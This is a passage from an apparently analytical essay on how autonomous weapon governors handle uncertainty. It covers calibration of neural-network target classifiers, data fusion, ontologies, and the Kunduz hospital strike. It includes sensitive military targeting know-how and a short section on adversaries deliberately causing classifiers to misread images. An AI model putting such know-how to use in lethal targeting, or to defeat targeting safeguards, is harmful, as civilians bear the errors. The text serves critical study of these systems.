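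Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, doesn't need such a number. It divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities, so evidence can support "combatant", "civilian" or "one or the other". The belief in "combatant" is the mass that specifically supports it. The plausibility of "combatant" is all the mass consistent with it, which equals 1 minus the belief in "civilian".

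| What the system knows | Bayesian probability of "combatant" | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with both classes assumed equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the people here are combatants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Bayesian figure is the same in both rows, while the Dempster–Shafer figures distinguish ignorance from well-founded doubt. This distinction suits a governor that fires only when belief exceeds τ, because ignorance then doesn't count as support for an attack. The robot can also treat a wide gap between belief and plausibility as a sign that more information might help.

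The theory can also mislead, especially about base rates. A detector that works perfectly 90% of the time and guesses at random otherwise is right 95% of the time. A positive reading from it puts a mass of 0.9 on "combatant" and 0.1 on "one or the other". After two positive readings, Dempster's rule for combining independent evidence gives a belief of 0.99, since only 0.1 × 0.1 of the mass remains uncommitted. The Bayesian calculation for the town, which used the base rate, gave 88%. An engineer can add the base rate as further evidence, but only if it is known.

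The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that conflicting evidence can produce even stranger results. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "ambulance" and 0.01 to "troop carrier", while another assigns 0.99 to "school bus" and 0.01 to "troop carrier". Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Only "troop carrier" has support from both sensors, so it receives a belief of 1. The combined evidence therefore supports destroying the vehicle, even though each sensor assigned 0.99 to a protected type.

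The fault comes from treating fallible sensors as able to rule a possibility out completely. It isn't peculiar to Dempster–Shafer theory, because Bayesian updating gives the same answer if it uses these figures as likelihoods and starts from equal priors. If the engineer moves 10% of each sensor's mass to "any of the three", the belief in "troop carrier" falls from 100% to about 1%. The system could also refuse to fire whenever its sources conflict this much.

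For most identification tasks, Bayesian updating with a range of plausible base rates is probably the better choice. The drone in the valley could calculate λ for combatant shares between 0.1% and 10%, and fire only if the lowest result exceeds τ. This accounts for ignorance of the base rate and for how rare combatants may be. Someone still has to choose the range, and a range that is too narrow brings back the original problem.

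### What is lost when a probability becomes a fact

Once λ exceeds τ, the system can post the assertion as true. The rule checker then treats a certainty of 0.951 the same as one of 0.9999, and does not account for the remaining chance that the assertion is false.

These doubts add up when an attack depends on several assertions. Suppose an attack is lawful only if the target is an enemy, is inside the kill zone, has not surrendered, is not near a hospital and is not near a cultural landmark. If each assertion is 95% certain and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The governor would fire even though there is a 23% chance that at least one condition fails. For all five to be true with 95% probability, each would need to be about 99% certain.

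The assertions may not be independent, since a bad position fix, for example, could make three of them wrong at once. However they are related, the probability that all five are true lies between 75% and 95%, so meeting the threshold for each assertion separately guarantees only 75% for the attack as a whole.

A high threshold can also weaken the governor's protection of places such as cemeteries. Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance that a walled field is a cemetery. If it posts "target is near a cultural landmark" only above 0.95, it posts nothing, and the attack may proceed as if there were no cemetery. At a ratio of 19 to 1 in the cost formula, the drone should fire only if it is more than 95% sure that there is no cemetery, so it should post the landmark assertion once the chance of one reaches 5%. Arkin's scheme permits this because each perceptual class has its own τ, but whoever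 sets the thresholds must remember that caution requires a high τ for "combatant" and a low one for "cemetery".

Repeated checks add another risk because the governor rebuilds its evidence for each proposed attack. If it uses only the latest reading, and each reading has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a particular civilian for a combatant, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 readings is about 64%. A system that accumulates evidence avoids most of this problem because the correct readings count against a mistaken one.

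Designers could instead apply the rules to the probabilities themselves and set one threshold for the probability that the whole attack is lawful. That would preserve the information about uncertainty, but the software would need a model of how the possible errors depend on each other. A lawyer would also find the calculation harder to inspect than a list of true and false statements.

### Accuracy on a test set

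The rules of engagement in an example by Akay and colleagues show how easily a statistic about a detector can replace certainty about a target. An autonomous weapon on patrol observes a light armoured formation approaching, with no known civilians in the area. The rules require the classifier to have an overall accuracy of at least 88% on datasets of known targets. The example also gives the classifier's precision for targets as 85% (the share of flagged objects that really are targets) and its recall as 75% (the share of targets that it flags). For non-targets, precision is 95% and recall is 92%.

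Akay and colleagues say they assumed the 88% for the concept, and they use none of these figures to calculate their weights and rankings. The example therefore isn't evidence that 88% is enough, or that any classifier achieves it in combat.

An accuracy requirement is a reasonable test of whether to deploy a classifier at all, but it can't replace λ. Suppose half the test images show vehicles in daylight, where the classifier is right 98% of the time, and half show them at dusk, where it is right 78% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but the relevant figure for a vehicle at dusk is 78%. Even that is an average over vehicles, some of which are much easier to recognise than others.

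Accuracy also depends on the mix of targets and non-targets. Suppose a detector with the example's two recall figures were used in the town where 2% of people are combatants. For every 1,000 people, it would flag 15 of the 20 combatants and about 78 of the 980 civilians. Its overall accuracy would be about 92%, which is above the minimum, but only about 16% of the people it flagged would be combatants. A detector that labelled everyone a civilian would be 98% accurate. The 88% rule treats a town the same as an armoured formation, which is a much easier case.

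The governor needs λ to be calibrated, so that about 95% of targets with a λ of 0.95 really are combatants. Neural networks are often too confident. Checking calibration in the field requires reliable records of whom each attack killed, which forces don't always have. An investigation of coalition air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, described in Just Security, found that one in five strikes killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a legitimate target, but many deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. If a force records such civilians as combatants, its data will wrongly support the system's high confidence.

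## Neural-network perception and false confidence

The certainty value λ now usually comes from a neural network, a program that learns to recognise things from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of detector for finding people and vehicles in military footage, all of them neural networks.

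In 2009, Arkin and colleagues did not advocate "subsymbolic" machine learning, such as neural networks, which store what they have learned as numerical weights, for any of the ethical components, including the governor. They were concerned about responsibility, since an operator can't predict what a learning machine will do. But they didn't exclude it from the perception system that supplies λ. A network can therefore determine whether "target is discriminated" is true, even though every rule that uses this assertion can be inspected. Arkin and colleagues also wanted the operator to see, before the mission, an explanation of how the system determines that someone is a combatant. If a network makes that determination, the explanation might be little more than a score above a threshold.

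### How softmax produces a confidence

The last layer of a classifying network computes a number called a logit for each class it knows. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k. Suppose a network trained to recognize tanks, trucks and buses processes an image of a vehicle and computes logits of 5, 1 and 0.5. Softmax gives 0.97 for "tank", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for "bus", and the system uses 0.97 as λ.

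These numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't compare them with how often the network is right. If all three logits doubled, the network would still choose "tank", but with a confidence of 0.9995. Training tends to push logits apart in this way, because the usual training penalty keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, even after the network gets every training image right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found that the scores from a network that tells vehicles from animals were too close to 0 and 1.

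Softmax also assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the classes on its list, even when the object belongs to none of them. If those classes are tank, truck and bus, a combine harvester that looks much more like a tank than like a truck or bus will get a high λ.

### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of how far it departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

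ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |acc(S_b) − conf(S_b)|

S_b is the set of predictions in bin b and N is the total number of predictions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections of "combatant":

| Confidence | Detections | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
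| 0.95–1.00 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.085 |

The ECE is 0.125. With τ at 0.95, only the last row matters for a governor, but the ECE averages over all the rows, so it can be low even when the last row is badly calibrated. If only 50 of the 1,000 detections were in that row and the network were perfectly calibrated otherwise, the ECE would be 0.0085, which looks excellent, yet a fifth of the people the system cleared for attack would still be civilians.

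A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a model's confidence scores are informative. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor can be calibrated by reporting its overall success rate as its confidence in every prediction. Those scores would be the same for correct and incorrect identifications.

Detectors also have to locate objects, so someone must decide how closely a predicted box must match the true one to count as correct. The standard test divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and usually requires a result of at least 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this works badly for people in infrared images from drones. If a box of 4 by 12 pixels is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the score is 0.30, so the detection counts as an error even though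 it is plainly on the person. The same shift of a 32-by-96 box gives about 0.87. Training a detector to match its confidence to this test made its calibration worse, because it learned to assign low confidence to good detections. A distance-based test worked better. Even with perfect calibration, though, the detector's confidence would indicate only how likely it is to have found a person, not whether that person is a combatant.

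### What the rule checker receives

In the invented example, the system posts "target is discriminated" for all 500 detections in the last row, assuming each has a confidence above 0.95. Their mean confidence of 0.97 suggests that about 15 are wrong, but 100 are, so the accuracy is 80%. Under the cost formula, that accuracy corresponds to a ratio of 4 to 1, whereas a threshold of 0.95 implies 19 to 1. The force would be firing at a lower standard than the one it chose, even though nobody had changed the threshold or the rules.

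No later rule can detect this error, because the checker receives the same assertion whether the detection is right or wrong. Passing λ to the checker wouldn't help, because λ itself is wrong. A prohibition might stop some of the 100 attacks for an unrelated reason, such as a nearby hospital, and another sensor might contradict the first. Otherwise, to find the error, someone has to compare the network's outputs with the truth for many targets, which the governor can't do.

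### When conditions change

A network that is well calibrated in testing can lose that calibration in use when the data it receives differs from the data it was trained on. This difference, called distribution shift, can come from smoke, snow, a new camera or a vehicle that was not in the training data.

Lehmann and colleagues tested this with 16 pretrained networks. They added a small classifier to each, trained it to sort satellite and aerial images by type of scene, and then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five grades of severity. On clean images, the networks were right 84% of the time on average, with an ECE of about 0.04. Their accuracy on degraded images was much lower:

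| Simulated condition | Accuracy at grade 3 | Accuracy at grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Confidence did not fall nearly as far. Under the heaviest cloud, the networks' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all of them were overconfident. Calibration on clean images did not predict calibration under grade 3 cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Under every kind of degradation, networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

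The degradation was synthetic, and the heaviest cloud covered the whole image, so people would do badly too. But a person looking at solid cloud knows he can't see the ground.

Radar penetrates cloud, but networks that identify vehicles in radar images can rely on the background instead of the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which networks score about 99%. A network trained on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge, still named the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained on two simple scenes was 97% accurate there but only 23% accurate in three cluttered scenes it hadn't seen. Hiding the background raised the 23% to 31%,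 so the network had been using the background of the training scenes as a clue, which made it less accurate in the new ones.

Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. It averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another test, the training data included 30 vehicle types at the test angle but the other ten only from 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and labeled almost 90% of their images as one of the 30. This could happen to a force whose image library showed enemy tanks from every angle but local farm trucks from only one. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, so they don't show how many of the errors would pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

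Work on actual military footage has a similar gap. Liezenga and colleagues took detectors trained on civilian images and tested them on 3,316 frames from sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and partly hidden vehicles. The best detector scored nearly 30% on average precision, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%. Further training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. The researchers conclude that training on military data is still necessary. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, so labeling both a bus and a battle tank "vehicle" counted as correct. Liezenga and colleagues did not report calibration.

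A change in the base rate of combatants can also make a classifier miscalibrated, even if every image looks like the training images. If half the people in the training data were combatants, a perfectly calibrated 0.97 probability that someone is a combatant should drop to about 0.40 in a town where only 2% of people are combatants.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that deep networks are systematically overconfident, and showed that temperature scaling could help. This simple correction divides all the logits by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the tank's 0.97 becomes 0.81. An engineer picks the T that best fits the network's record on labelled images it didn't train on.

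With only two classes, such as combatant and civilian, temperature scaling has the same effect on firing decisions as moving the threshold. A temperature of T = 2 with a threshold of τ = 0.95 clears the same targets as unscaled scores with a threshold of about 0.997. Temperature scaling can't help the system tell right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling should make confidence roughly match accuracy on average if new images resemble the ones used to choose the temperature, T, but it guarantees nothing about an individual target. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that it frequently fails when new data differ even moderately. Lehmann and colleagues found the same when they chose T using 400 clean images per dataset. Under grade 3 cloud, scaling changed the mean expected calibration error of the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403.

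*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes such failures to overly optimistic estimates of accuracy in the new setting, and proposes estimating that accuracy from unlabelled images taken there. This could help a force that has pictures from the front but no reliable labels, though the estimate would need checking. Older data are a poor substitute. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) notes that one infrared dataset of military vehicles dates from 2006 and has stationary, similar backgrounds. A value of T chosen on that dataset might not suit a different landscape.

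An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs the system averages. If the outputs differ, the average is less extreme and λ falls. This works to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, which is not guaranteed. For example, networks trained on the same library may all have learned that tanks stand on grass, and would then all classify a tractor in a meadow as a tank.

Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles of five helped somewhat under moderate cloud but left large errors. With one of the pretrained networks, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at grade 3 but raised it by 0.027 at grade 5. This was a fairly weak test of ensembles, because the five members shared one pretrained network and differed only in the small classifier on top. But *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that ensembles were poorly calibrated and lost some accuracy in 3D object detection, even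 without any shift.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate score for how much an image differs from the training data, so that the robot can hold fire when the score is high. One method measures how far the network's internal representation of an object lies from the average for each known class. It assumes that the representations of unfamiliar objects will lie far from all of these averages.

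Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested this assumption on two sets of radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They withheld one type during training and checked whether various scores could identify it. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen unknown ship as more uncertain than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50%.

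Softmax confidence scored between 42% and 75%. A score below 50% means the network was generally more confident about unknown ships than known ones. Distance from the known classes scored better overall, but its results ranged from 88% for tankers in one dataset to 48% for tankers in the other. Each figure is the best of six models, so a force that had to choose a model in advance should expect lower scores.

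The unknown objects that are hardest to detect are also the ones that matter most in targeting. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, note that networks often give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that resemble known classes. An unfamiliar ambulance built on a military chassis is an example. Out-of-distribution detection would probably be more reliable for objects that look nothing like the known classes.

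### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The steps are:

1. For each of n labelled images, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax score of the true class.
2. Sort the values of s and let q be the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
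3. For a new target, include every class for which 1 − p is at most q.

If the network was often confidently wrong on the labelled images, q will be high. If q is 0.98, a person with scores of 0.97 for combatant and 0.03 for civilian gets both labels, because 1 − 0.03 is less than 0.98. A governor that required the set to contain only "combatant" would hold fire here, even though λ exceeds 0.95.

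The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but it is an average over all targets, and the weapon fires at only some of them. Suppose the guarantee allows 50 errors in 1,000 people. If the method gives 100 of them the single label "combatant", and all 50 errors are in that group, half the group are civilians and the guarantee still holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a milder case. On a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% degraded photographs, standard conformal prediction met its 90% target overall but fell short on the images where the network was least reliable.

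The guarantee also requires the labelled images and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) states this assumption. The assumption is plausible for a camera over the same airfield from one hour to the next, but much less so when the front moves into a city. An enemy who changes tactics after each attack also makes the order of the images matter.

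### Abstaining

The simplest response to low confidence is to hold fire or ask a person. Doing so makes the remaining decisions more accurate if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. Accuracy rose on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse, and for a few networks it became slightly negative. The networks made many of their mistakes with high confidence, so dropping the low-confidence predictions did not remove those mistakes.

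A threshold that worked in testing can also cause a weapon to fail to detect an object in the field, such as an ambulance beside the target. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews detectors whose thresholds were set using data like their training data, and notes that this doesn't guarantee any particular rate of missed objects once conditions shift.

Basing abstention on facts that don't come from the network seems more promising. Shaya suggests comparing the radar's viewing angle with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The system already has both angles. Such a check would suit Arkin's design, because an engineer could write it as a prohibition that anyone can read. But it would cover only problems that someone had anticipated, and viewing angle is easier to measure than, say, how much a village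 differs from those in the training data.

### An enemy who wants the network to be wrong

The tests above involve accidents of weather or geometry, but an enemy can also look for the network's mistakes and cause them deliberately. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, which the law generally allows. Some fighters also pose as civilians to attack, which the law forbids. To deceive a network, the enemy only needs to produce an image that the network misreads, even if it wouldn't fool a person. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports deliberate alterations to the input that greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy while its softmax confidence scores stayed high.

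Deception breaks the assumptions behind all of these remedies. An error rate of 2% measured in testing describes only the test cases, and an enemy who finds a way to reliably cause one mistake can do so repeatedly. Calibration data collected before the enemy found this trick won't include it. An enemy might want the weapon to hold fire, or to attack civilians for propaganda or to discredit its owner. Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder because the enemy has to fool all of them consistently.

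### Vision-language models as observers

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. An ordinary detector can report only the classes on its list, but a vision-language model could report that people are carrying a coffin, that a man has raised his hands or that a building has a red cross on its roof. Many targeting rules depend on such facts about actions and relations. In the cemetery scenario, a vision-language model might have reported "funeral in progress", which the prototype could not represent.

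The system would still have to translate the model's answer into the exact terms of a rule and assign it a certainty value. If the model's description includes the soldiers but omits the graves, the cemetery is again missing from the governor's representation of the battlefield. Asking the model directly whether there are graves would be better, provided that its confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct.

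Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models of a kind that can run without a network connection. Each had to choose which of four foods appeared in each of 100 photographs, shown in clean and degraded versions. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. The other model almost never gave a usable confidence score.

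Ferdous also computed confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the words of their answers. For Qwen2-VL, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC above 90% in most conditions. That result is less solid than it looks, because the model made only one mistake on the 100 clean photographs, so the AUROC for clean images depends on that single mistake. In severe low light, where the model made 78 mistakes, the AUROC was only 62%, which can't be distinguished statistically from chance. Choosing a temperature on clean images made the stated confidence worse in low light, raising the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous did not test larger models, which might do better, and the photographs were of food, so the results may not apply to a battlefield.

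A single confidence score can also mix up evidence from an image with assumptions from context. If a model's input says that a convoy is in a war zone, the model might give high confidence that the trucks are military whatever the image shows. *VL-Calibration* (2026) presents a training method intended to prevent this by having the model output separate confidences for perception and reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained this way on mathematical problems with pictures. When they replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one, its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original model. Hiding part of the model's reasoning from it lowered its confidence slightly, but hiding all the reasoning brought the confidence back up. A larger model trained by the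 same method had an ECE of 0.081, which would look good in a test report.

A designer could still use such a model by setting a low threshold for detecting signs that people should be protected, such as raised hands or a funeral. But if the model classifies a man as a combatant, its confidence score shouldn't count towards the threshold for firing at him.

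## Data fusion and ontologies as sources of the situation model

Even a perfect detector would miss many of the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. Suppose a drone correctly identifies an enemy truck on a road. Its camera can't show that a ceasefire began at noon or that the road is the boundary of another unit's area, and it may not show the friendly scouts hiding in a barn nearby. Some of these facts exist only because people signed an agreement or issued an order, and they reach the weapon only if someone records them and a network delivers the record in time.

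Arkin assigned this job to the Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's name in the 2000s for its worldwide networks and data services. His diagram of the governor shows the Grid as a single box that supplies information from outside the robot. The Pentagon has since renamed it the Department of Defense Information Network. A network only carries data, so other software has to combine it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US commands use for targeting. Maven takes in more than 150 data inputs, according to *Minab School Strike*, a Free Press Journal article based on a Bloomberg investigation.

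### One vehicle through the JDL levels

Data fusion means combining data to estimate the state of something. Engineers usually describe it with a model that a US military group, the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), drew up in the late 1980s. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), some of whom have worked on the model for decades, trace its history in *Evolution of the JDL Model*. It divides fusion into levels, shown here for a white van driving through a town:

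| Level | What the system estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Patterns in raw sensor data | A warm patch is moving across a cooler background |
| 1, object | The position, movement and identity of one thing | The patch is a white van heading north at 40 km/h |
| 2, situation | Relations among things | The van belongs to a clinic and is carrying people wounded in a firefight |
| 3, impact | What will or could happen | The van will reach the hospital in six minutes, and a strike on it would kill patients |
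| 4, process refinement | How well the system itself is working | The camera lost the van for 40 seconds, so the system may now be tracking a different one |

Few of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful belong to levels 0 and 1. A level 1 classifier might detect a red cross on the van, but the emblem only signals protection. In law, the van is a medical transport because a competent authority has assigned it exclusively to medical transportation. That assignment is a relation between the van and an organisation, so it belongs to level 2, as do membership of an armed force and nearness to a hospital. The harm a strike would cause belongs to level 3. Level 4 covers whether the information is recent enough to rely on.

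Despite their numbers, the levels need not run in order. Steinberg and colleagues point out that the original diagram connected them through a shared channel, so information could pass in any direction. For example, knowing that the van left a hospital (level 2) helps to identify it as an ambulance (level 1). A machine-learning system might skip levels and infer a situation directly from measurements. This could be a problem for a governor, because a network that labels a whole scene "ambush" gives the rule checker no separate assertions about who is armed and who is just standing there.

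Automation is most mature at the lower levels. Radar and air defence systems have processed signals and tracked moving objects automatically for decades. Identifying those objects automatically is less reliable, as the low scores on military footage in Liezenga and colleagues' comparison showed.

Level 2 estimates relations among objects. Passmore notes in *Reclassifying Fusion* that estimating the properties of single objects usually involves relatively few variables, whereas the number of possible relations grows quickly as objects are added. A scene with 30 people and vehicles contains 435 pairs. If each pair is either related or unrelated, there are 2^435 possible patterns, or about 10^131. No program can test them all, so it needs assumptions about which relations are likely, and these may come from a different war or culture.

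Few machine-learning methods for situation or impact assessment existed as recently as 2021. Vision-language models can now describe relations in a picture, but their stated confidence is unreliable. At level 3, software can model the physical effects of a weapon much better than it can predict what people will do. Some level 4 tasks, such as calculating how old a record is, are easy to automate, but detecting that an old record has become false is much harder.

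Analysts therefore still do much of the work at level 2. One level 2 task Steinberg lists is force structure analysis, which includes working out which units belong to which formation. Analysts store their conclusions in databases, and a governor that draws on those databases relies on judgements that may be years old.

### Ontologies and military data models

Combining databases requires their terms to match. One agency might record a "trauma centre" and another a "hospital", while the governor's rule mentions a "medical facility". An ontology is a machine-readable set of definitions that specifies the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. For example:

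- TraumaCentre ⊑ Hospital
- Hospital ⊑ MedicalFacility

The symbol ⊑ means that everything of the first kind is also of the second. Software can infer from these statements that a building recorded as a trauma centre is a medical facility, so the rule applies. Without them, the software might fail to apply the rule because the record and the rule use different terms.

Steinberg and colleagues recall that engineers using the JDL model to integrate US Navy systems had to clarify the basic terms "entity" and "object". Software engineers use "entity" for the real thing and "object" for the machine's representation of it. The two can differ, for example when a building changes its use but its representation stays the same.

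The Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP), a group of NATO members and other states, develops the MIP Information Model, a common data model, so that their command systems can exchange information. It grew out of an earlier model, JC3IEDM, which became a NATO standard. JC3IEDM stores each object separately from its type and its current status, so a vehicle's status can change from "unknown" to "friend" without changing the record of its type. JC3IEDM also has fields for who reported a status, when, and how credible the report is.

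A governor could use those fields to reject old or doubtful reports. But JC3IEDM's "hostile" status identifies which side something belongs to, not its legal status. An enemy ambulance is both hostile and protected, so if an engineer translated "hostile" directly into "lawful target", the governor would treat the ambulance as a lawful target.

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is much more abstract, with a few dozen classes, none specific to war. It separates things that persist through time, such as a building, from processes, such as an attack. It also has a class for roles, such as being a school, which a thing has because of its circumstances and can lose without any physical change. The Common Core Ontologies build on BFO with more specific classes for people, organisations, equipment, facilities and events. In 2024, the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies adopted both as baseline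 standards for developing ontologies. Adopting them may make errors in older databases easier to find if it leads agencies to connect their data, but it doesn't correct those errors.

Palantir also uses the word "ontology" for the data layer in its products, but that layer is closer to a database. Customers define object types such as "vehicle", properties such as "speed", links such as "belongs to unit", and actions that users can take on an object. The object types in the Pentagon's version of Maven aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a building's protected status has an expiry date or would stop a user from nominating the building as a target.

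### Three legal terms as data

Many data models treat "medical facility" as an ordinary class, but they would represent it better as a role with a start date, an end date and a source, because a building becomes a hospital when people start using it as one. The organisation that runs the hospital can supply its location, and an analyst can enter it. Someone has to judge separately whether the hospital has lost its protection through misuse. If a database has only one "protected" field, a clerk can't record both that a building is still a hospital and that a commander considers it a lawful target.

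Under Additional Protocol I, a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. His status can change to "surrendered" within a second, so an analyst in an office is unlikely to record the change in time. The weapon's own sensors would have to detect it, or a soldier nearby would have to report it. A prisoner database doesn't help at that moment, because it lists people only after their capture. He can also lose the status, for instance by picking up his rifle again.

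Whether a civilian is "taking a direct part in hostilities" is a judgement about what that person is doing. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three conditions that must all hold: the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be intended to support one side against the other. Sensors may help with the first two, but the third depends on the purpose of the act, since a man who takes a soldier's rifle could be a fighter or an ordinary thief.

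A data model should therefore store this judgement as a claim about a particular act, with a time and the name of the person who made it. If an analyst adds the label "fighter" to the man's record, the label may remain after he has gone back to farming. Behaviour observed over weeks can support the judgement, but someone still has to decide what the behaviour means.

### Open-world and closed-world storage

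A governor may have to check whether there is a medical facility within 500 metres of a target. If nobody has recorded one, an ordinary relational database returns an empty list, and the program that sent the query will usually treat this as "no". Such databases can mark a value as unknown, but only inside an existing record, which an unrecorded clinic does not have.

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which BFO and the Common Core Ontologies use, makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement is unknown if neither it nor its negation follows from the stated facts. If there are no records of a clinic nearby, for example, it remains unknown whether there is one. A governor with three truth values could use this result directly, but Arkin's prototype would need a rule for converting it to true or false.

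To get a definite "no", someone has to state that the list is complete:

MedicalFacilityInDistrict ≡ {ClinicA, ClinicB}

This means that clinics A and B are the only medical facilities in the district. Software can then infer that the building beside the target isn't a medical facility, but only if the data also specifies that the building is neither A nor B. OWL allows one thing to have several names, so "Clinic A" and "the building on Market Street" could refer to the same place. As with the unmapped cemetery, the completeness statement will be wrong if the survey behind it missed a facility.

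Engineers can also undo the open-world assumption by accident. SPARQL, a standard query language for ontology data, has an operator called NOT EXISTS, which succeeds if the stored data contain no match. If a programmer uses it to check for clinics, the query treats an unrecorded clinic as nonexistent, just as an ordinary database would. Reviewers of a weapon that fires on people should therefore check its queries as carefully as its storage format.

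The open-world assumption only addresses missing records. It can't help if the record exists but doesn't reach the weapon, as happened in Kunduz, or if the record is false, as it was in Minab.

### The hospital on the list in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. The organization had given US officials the correct coordinates. According to a summary of the military investigation from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, the hospital's location was properly entered in the no-strike database, but the crew did not have the list.

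Afghan forces had requested a strike on a building that the Taliban occupied. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, so the crew hadn't prepared adequately. One of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way, so the crew couldn't receive updates from several headquarters. The hospital roughly matched the description of the Taliban building, which was about 400 metres away, and the crew mistook the hospital for it. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reported that General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed that nobody was firing from the hospital.

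General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to its operational headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there could still have caught the mistake because they had access to the no-strike list, but they didn't realise that the coordinates matched an entry.

A computer can compare coordinates with a list almost instantly. If the gunship had carried a copy of the list and a governor that checked it, the governor could have blocked the attack without a working radio. Kunduz is therefore good evidence for one part of Arkin's idea. It also shows that a central database isn't enough, because a weapon that may lose contact needs its own copy and a way to tell how old that copy is.

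The investigation blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures", according to KPBS (2016). The Pentagon maintained that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Doctors Without Borders disagreed, and said many questions were still unanswered when the report came out.

### The outdated record in Minab

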